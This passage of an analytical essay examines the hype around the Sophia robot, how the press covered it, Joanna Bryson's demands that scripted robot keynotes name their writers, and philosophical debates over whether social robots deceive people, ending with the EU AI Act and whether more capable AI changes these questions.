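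Goertzel's denial is true of Goertzel himself, but it does not clear the company. As chief scientist, he gave a careful account to readers of Quartz and The Verge, while Hanson, the founder, gave a less careful one to a national television audience. Even when Hanson was careful, the robot's performance could work against him. CHRO South Africa's *Sophia's creator Dr David Hanson tells all* reports that he argued at a 2019 conference in Johannesburg that the robot would never have human emotional intelligence, then adds that "Sophia seemed to have other ideas".

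### How the press covered the robot

LeCun had blamed the press as well as the company. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Threat or Trailblazer*, Ivo van Lemmen examined how far online news repeated the exaggerations in Hanson Robotics' marketing. Van Lemmen gathered 111 English-language articles about Sophia by hand and studied them using critical discourse analysis and topic modelling. Critical discourse analysis is a close reading of how a text's wording presents its subject. Topic modelling is a statistical method in which a program finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles, and the researcher decides what topic each group represents.

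Van Lemmen found several topics in which the articles overstated Sophia's competence, along with traces of moral panic. Van Lemmen concluded that some news media had passed on the misleading marketing.

The evidence shows that some coverage exaggerated, but it doesn't establish what share did, because van Lemmen did not choose the articles at random. The topics depend partly on van Lemmen's own labels, which a student working through a hundred or so articles has little scope to check against other researchers' readings. The articles also don't show what their readers believed. Van Lemmen calls the thesis exploratory, and it is useful as exploratory work because it documents a set of cases that make it hard to maintain that the press merely reported what it saw.

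Some articles contained both corrections and exaggerations. Edwards (2017) admits that "Clearly, Sophia isn't perfect", but the headline, *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, presents the robot as intelligent. Ghosh, reporting LeCun's attack, explains that Sophia is more like a chatbot with no understanding of what it is doing and corrects one of Goertzel's exaggerations about Facebook, but ends by pointing readers to Business Insider's latest interview with the robot.

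### Who wrote the keynote?

In *The Political Choreography of the Sophia Robot*, Parviainen and Coeckelbergh study the robot's public performances rather than the debate about its intelligence and legal status. Bryson took a similar but more practical approach. She wanted to know who was responsible for what a machine said or did on stage.

She had raised the question over Sophia's citizenship, telling The Verge that if AI systems could be legal persons, companies could "pass off both legal and tax liability" to them. Beth Singler, a Cambridge researcher who was more relaxed about robot rights, pointed out in the same article that someone could easily add a request for rights to a robot's set of replies. Goertzel answered that in Saudi Arabia, rights for a robot seemed to accompany more rights for humans. He mentioned the decision to let women drive, which the kingdom had announced a month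 before it made Sophia a citizen.

In November 2018 the organisers of the World AI Show in Mauritius invited Bryson to speak, and then announced Sophia's participation as if the robot were a person. Bryson wrote that she could not take part if they were claiming that a robot was giving a keynote, and called this "fraud". The organisers sent back a long and considerate reply about how much the meeting mattered to Africa. Bryson said she did not see how a charade about who controls technology would help African farmers, and set two conditions:

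1. The organisers must make clear that the robot was reading a speech somebody else had prepared, and say who that was.
2. One of the robot's programmers must sit on the panel and take questions from the other speakers.

Bryson could not make the trip. On 30 November she reported hearing that the show had made clear that the keynote was completely scripted. She had also heard that it presented the robot as a Saudi citizen, a claim she considered false.

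This was a partial success at most. Bryson's account is second-hand, and she does not report that the organisers named the writer or put a programmer on the panel. They may have planned to disclose the script anyway. Still, the audience knew that the robot's keynote was scripted, which is roughly what the Sharkeys' rule requires. Bryson later appeared on the same programme as Sophia at a banking event, where the organisers again admitted that the robot was scripted.

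British MPs had done something similar a month earlier. The House of Commons Education Committee invited Pepper, a robot from Middlesex University, to a hearing on AI and education. According to Times Higher Education's *Middlesex robot ‘gives evidence’ to MPs* (2018), the committee said beforehand that it would be clear on the day that the robot's answers were not spontaneous. A disclosure like that takes only one sentence, but it does not name the writer, which mattered most to Bryson. The audience learns that someone wrote the answers but not whom to question.

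Who writes a machine's words matters far more when the machine holds public office. In late 2025, the organisers of an anti-corruption conference in Vienna asked Bryson to join a panel with Diella, an AI system presented as Albania's "Minister of State for AI". Bryson wrote that they were giving a platform to "regulatory capture and evasion". Regulatory capture occurs when an outside interest gains control of the people meant to regulate it. Sophia's hosts had at least admitted to scripting their events, but to Bryson's knowledge nobody had revealed who was programming Diella or whose interests it represented.

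Her second letter warned the organisers that she would ask on stage how the "minister" was built, who was responsible for its actions, and how its decisions were recorded. She also asked how something without legal personality could be a minister, given that Albania had signed up to a UNESCO recommendation against legal personality for AI systems. These questions go well beyond the conditions for Mauritius, because a minister's decisions bind people and someone has to answer for them, while for a scripted keynote it is enough to name the speechwriter.

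On 9 December 2025 the organisers told Bryson that the AI "minister" would not be on the panel, because they had chosen in-person speakers. They did not say whether her letters had affected the decision, and her questions about Diella went unanswered.

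## What counts as deception by a robot, and whether abler machines change the answer

When Bryson accused the Mauritius organisers of fraud, she implied that somebody meant to deceive the audience. Robot makers usually deny any such intent, often sincerely. Goertzel said he had never pretended that Sophia was close to human-level intelligence, and hardly anyone who met the robot can have mistaken it for a woman. In a 2021 paper on social robots, Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue that deception can still occur.

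### Deception without intention

The Sharkeys judge deception from the standpoint of the person who ends up with the false belief. If an old man believes that a robot cares about him, he is deceived, even if its designers only wanted to cheer him up. This is deception without intention, because nobody meant to create the false belief. The philosopher Sissela Bok had already separated deception from intention in her work on lying. A lie requires an intention to deceive, but a tired or misinformed speaker can deceive people by sincerely repeating a falsehood.

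Some of the Sharkeys' supporting cases come from biology. Birds leave the viceroy butterfly alone, though it is good to eat, because it has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible. The resemblance evolved without any butterfly planning it. In another case, care home staff give baby dolls to people with dementia to stir memories and start conversations. The manufacturers made the dolls as toys, but some residents believe they are looking after a real baby, try to feed it, and give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

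The butterfly and the doll are less alike than the Sharkeys suggest. The viceroy's markings persist because they mislead birds, so it makes sense to call them deceptive even without a deceiver. Nobody sells dolls because they mislead people with dementia, and a resident who thinks a doll is a baby might just be mistaken. If every false belief about an object counts as deception, the word becomes much less useful. Social robots are probably more like the butterfly, because a company that finds customers warming to a robot's sighs and glances will keep those features in the next model, whatever its engineers think about robot minds.

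The Sharkeys do not think that all such deception is wrong. They judge it by its likely effects on individuals and society, whatever its makers intended. Paro, a furry robot seal used in therapy for older people, may lead some of them to think it is alive, but there is evidence that it improves their health and well-being. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is much stricter. He holds that anyone who imagines a relationship with a robot fails in a duty to see the world as it is.

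The Sharkeys fear that people will form false attachments to robots. Children might come to prefer a companion that always listens and puts up with them, and so miss the give and take of friendship. Older people might confide in a robot without realising who else receives the information, and their families might visit less because the robot seems to provide company. A company could also use the bond to sell things. Researchers have seen toddlers at a day-care centre bond with a robot over five months, so there is evidence that at least the attachments form.

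The evidence of damage is weaker. For babies, the Sharkeys rely on studies of Romanian orphanages and on Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s, in which infant monkeys had only wire or cloth "mothers" for company. In those cases the young had no living carer, so they are weak evidence about a child who has two parents and a robot. The Sharkeys themselves call the risks to children speculative, since nobody could ethically run an experiment to test them.

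The other harm is that people hand decisions to machines that cannot make them. A robot minding a child would have to tell whether the child has picked up scissors for a craft project or is about to put them in a toaster, and no programmer can list every such situation in advance. An education authority short of teachers might let a robot judge which children are misbehaving or ready to move on. Noel Sharkey's older worry about armed robots is similar, because there too somebody in charge may mistake a convincing manner for understanding.

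The Sharkeys call show robots harmless fun when the audience knows something about robots and can enjoy working out how the performance is done. They are more concerned about naive audiences, the very young, and older people with cognitive limitations, and they add in a footnote that a show can do harm by making people overestimate the technology. In 2006 they had asked roboticists only to be candid. By 2021 they no longer thought that was enough, which makes sense for care homes, where a resident may be told about the illusion and still believe it.

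### A scripted robot before ministers

Suppose a company takes a humanoid robot to a meeting of government ministers. The company's staff have collected the ministers' questions beforehand and loaded the answers. Everyone can see that it is a robot, but several ministers think it is working out its replies, and nobody corrects them.

Under the Sharkeys' definition, those ministers are deceived, but whether the company has done wrong depends on the likely consequences, such as a health minister ordering similar robots for hospital wards. The company could reply that ministers have advisers and procurement rules to prevent that. The Sharkeys' 2006 rule is quicker to apply and works better than the new one for an audience of officials, because under it the company was wrong to hide that its staff had written the replies, whatever the ministers did next.

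Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, are sceptical about a British principle that designers should not exploit vulnerable users by deception and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. According to the Sharkeys, Sorell and Draper hold that deception requires somebody to intentionally create the false belief that the robot is a real person or animal, and that it is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate the victim for selfish ends.

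The ministers don't believe this, so on this view nobody has deceived them, however much the company hoped they would misunderstand. That is hard to accept, because a dealer who winds back a car's mileage deceives the buyer even though the buyer knows it is a car. Sorell and Draper are more convincing about intention, because "deception" sounds like an accusation, and it seems unfair to make it against a toymaker whose doll ended up in a care home. The Sharkeys answer this objection by separating deception from blame. They say makers share the responsibility if they should have foreseen a harmful deception. A company that loads the answers in advance can foresee what the ministers will think.

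The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (2017), would rather avoid the word "deception". He starts from Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who compared computer interfaces to stage magic in 1993. Tognazzini thought designers could create a character with human warmth as long as they admitted, outside the theatre, that the computer was only "a very fast idiot". Coeckelbergh finds this attractive but thinks it makes the audience too passive. In his account, the designer, the user and the machine perform the illusion together, and the two humans share responsibility for it. He would ask whether the performance is good for the people in it, and who has the power to put it on.

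The question about power applies well to the ministers. Coeckelbergh objects to deceit when one person or group holds the power to practise it, and here the company knows how the show works while the ministers do not. But he wants to judge the performance without asking what the robot can really do, and a minister has to ask that, because a robot that recites well on a stage may be useless on a hospital ward. In Coeckelbergh's terms, the performance would then fail later, after the ministry has paid for it. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, argues against a related idea, that Erving Goffman's sociology of everyday life supports the claim that people can be friends with robots.

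Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, instead criticises the British principles for assuming that people will see a robot as a tool as long as its design is honest. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes, and viewers described the shapes as living beings, mostly persons, although nobody had disguised them. Prescott, who discloses that he is a director of a company developing companion robots, concludes that people may see minds in robots however plain the machinery is. He adds that they can do this without being fooled, as filmgoers do. So a minister can smile back at the robot without being deceived, but is deceived if they believe it understood the question.

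Prescott also worries about the opposite mistake, that people might keep treating a future robot as equipment even if it had real mental capacities, perhaps including the capacity to suffer. The principles do not allow for this possibility because they define robots as tools.

### Proof, quality marks and reminders

The Sharkeys divide responsibility for harmful deception among users, developers and marketers, and give none to the robot. Ronald Arkin reported in 2012 that his robots had deceived an observer about their route, but the Sharkeys point out that a programmer had written the deceptive behaviour by hand.

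The Sharkeys model their main proposal on drug regulation. Drug companies have to produce evidence about a drug before they sell it, and the Sharkeys would make robot companies show that a product causes no psychological harm and infringes no human rights. They would prohibit uses that involve babies, young children or vulnerable older people until the maker produced convincing evidence of benefit. This could amount to a permanent ban on uses that involve babies, because the Sharkeys also believe the most informative experiments would be unethical.

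The Sharkeys also suggest a quality mark that covers deception. It would be adapted from one that Noel Sharkey's Foundation for Responsible Robotics had piloted, which would assess products on eight principles, including privacy, transparency and well-being. Other measures would stop companion robots from using people's data to sell them things, and would limit exaggerated advertising, such as the claim that the Cozmo robot has "real emotions". Because the ministers are neither children nor patients, only the limits on advertising would do much about the robot that appeared before them.

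In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani offer designers a draft framework for deciding how much humanlike design is functionally necessary, socially appropriate and ethically permissible. Sophia's face would be hard to justify as functionally necessary unless the robot's function was to hold an audience's attention.

Matthias Scheutz, who studies people's emotional bonds with robots, had suggested a law requiring robots to keep reminding users that they are machines without emotions. The Sharkeys doubt that this would stop people growing attached, and they fear it would spoil the comfort that a robot pet gives to anxious patients. They cite no experiment on whether reminders work. The distress of *Robot Wars* audiences over Matilda supports their doubt about attachment, but reminders may do more to change people's beliefs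 than their feelings.

A lot also depends on how the disclosure is worded. The ministers can already see that the robot is a machine, so what they need to hear is "Our staff wrote these answers last week." The Mauritius organisers reportedly said something close to this.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. The duty does not apply where the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as it surely is with a robot whose skull is transparent. It is more useful on the telephone or in a chat window, where people cannot see what they are talking to. It does not require anyone to disclose who wrote a robot's words. And because the Act defines an AI system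 as one that infers from its input how to produce its output, a robot reciting a finished text may fall outside the Act.

### When "puppet" stops fitting

Much of this argument assumes that a person wrote the robot's words. Bryson worried in her 2018 post on the Mauritius conference that critics were focusing too much on robots as puppets, because "puppet" would become "a worse and worse metaphor" as AI improved.

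She was right, because Sophia's chatbot mostly chose among stock replies. But a language model composes answers to questions that nobody at the company has seen, so a critic who tells the ministers they are watching a puppet may now be misinforming them. Engineers have also used language models to plan a robot's actions.

Physical robots have improved quickly too. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin described that year's RoboCup, a robot football competition with 55 humanoid teams. The robots fall over less than they used to and can play without people following them around. Biswas still thinks a humanoid is rarely the right machine for a job, since a wheeled base is steadier and much easier to plan for. IBTimes UK's *China Can Build Kung FU Robots* (2026) reports that Chinese humanoids give impressive demonstrations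 but struggle with unfamiliar objects and changing surroundings. A spectator can draw the wrong conclusion from a kung fu display even if it involves no trickery.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025) that human language lures people into the hype about chatbots, much as human appearance lures them into the hype about humanoids. He wrote that one mistake behind the chatbot hype is confusing performance with competence. People see a system do one thing well and assume it knows everything else a person with that ability would know. This is close to the Sharkeys' account of the spectator, although the machines now do far more than Sophia did.

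Better machines reduce one of the two harms the Sharkeys describe and increase the other. Handing a decision to a machine is dangerous when it seems more capable than it is, and for many tasks the gap between apparent and actual ability has narrowed. But false attachment becomes more likely as machines get better at conversation. Sophia's trouble with long sentences probably kept many people from growing fond of it.

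Responsibility is harder to trace when a model composes what a robot says. Bryson wanted the Mauritius organisers to name whoever had prepared the keynote, which is hard to do if a model wrote it. Somebody still trained the model and gave it instructions, perhaps including what to say about the company's products, and the ministers ought to know about those instructions. The Sharkeys' test of what a maker should have foreseen still applies, because a company can predict that its companion robot will sometimes sound affectionate even if it cannot predict each sentence. Bryson, in *ethics and policy of technology*, calls it wrong to exploit people's ignorance by making them think AI is human, and observes that pretending a robot needs love makes it easier to sell.

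### Misdescribed, unintelligent or unfeeling

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that on 30 May 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Noel Sharkey replied, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". Sharkey attributed most of the risk to "the Natural stupidity of believing the hype", and pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Such systems can do harm without being clever, which supports Sharkey's worry about misplaced trust, but it doesn't justify flatly denying the extinction risk, because the faults of weak systems are a poor guide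 to the dangers of strong ones.

In criticizing hype, Sharkey has long mixed accusations that people misdescribed a machine with doubts about whether machines can think or feel. Supporting an accusation of misdescription requires only evidence about the particular demonstration. The tweet in which Sophia was "a bit hurt" was misleading in 2018, and later progress in AI doesn't change that. Likewise, to judge a new video of a humanoid folding shirts, viewers need to know whether a person was steering it and how many attempts it took.

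The claim that machines cannot be intelligent has held up worst. In 2009 Sharkey only doubted that they could be, though ArtsJournal summed up his position as "AI is a dangerous myth". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes the related view that the term "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing device since John McCarthy and colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. She says it groups together separate systems built for protein folding, chess, translation and many other tasks, which creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly.

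This is a useful warning to a minister who hears that "AI" has worked out the shapes of proteins and can therefore assess benefit claims. But it is out of date as a description of current language models. A single model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a proof without having been built specially for any of these tasks. If intelligence means being able to do a wide range of tasks that take thought, machines now have a good deal of it.

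Whether machines feel anything is a separate question, and their ability does little to settle it. The Sharkeys wrote in 2021 that robots are not sentient and will not be for the foreseeable future. That is about as safe as such claims get for Sophia, but people dispute it for newer systems. IFLScience's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2026) advises taking claims of AI consciousness with "a mountain of salt". A language model's statement that it feels hurt is poor evidence that it does, because the model learned from text in which people often say such things, but this doesn't prove that the model feels nothing.

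The Sharkeys' definition of deception requires a false belief, so it is hard to apply if nobody knows whether a machine feels. A company that sells the machine as a loving friend has still encouraged a belief it cannot support, and that may be a better complaint than deception. The same complaint would apply to a company that assured its customers, with no better evidence, that a machine of the kind Prescott worries about felt nothing.
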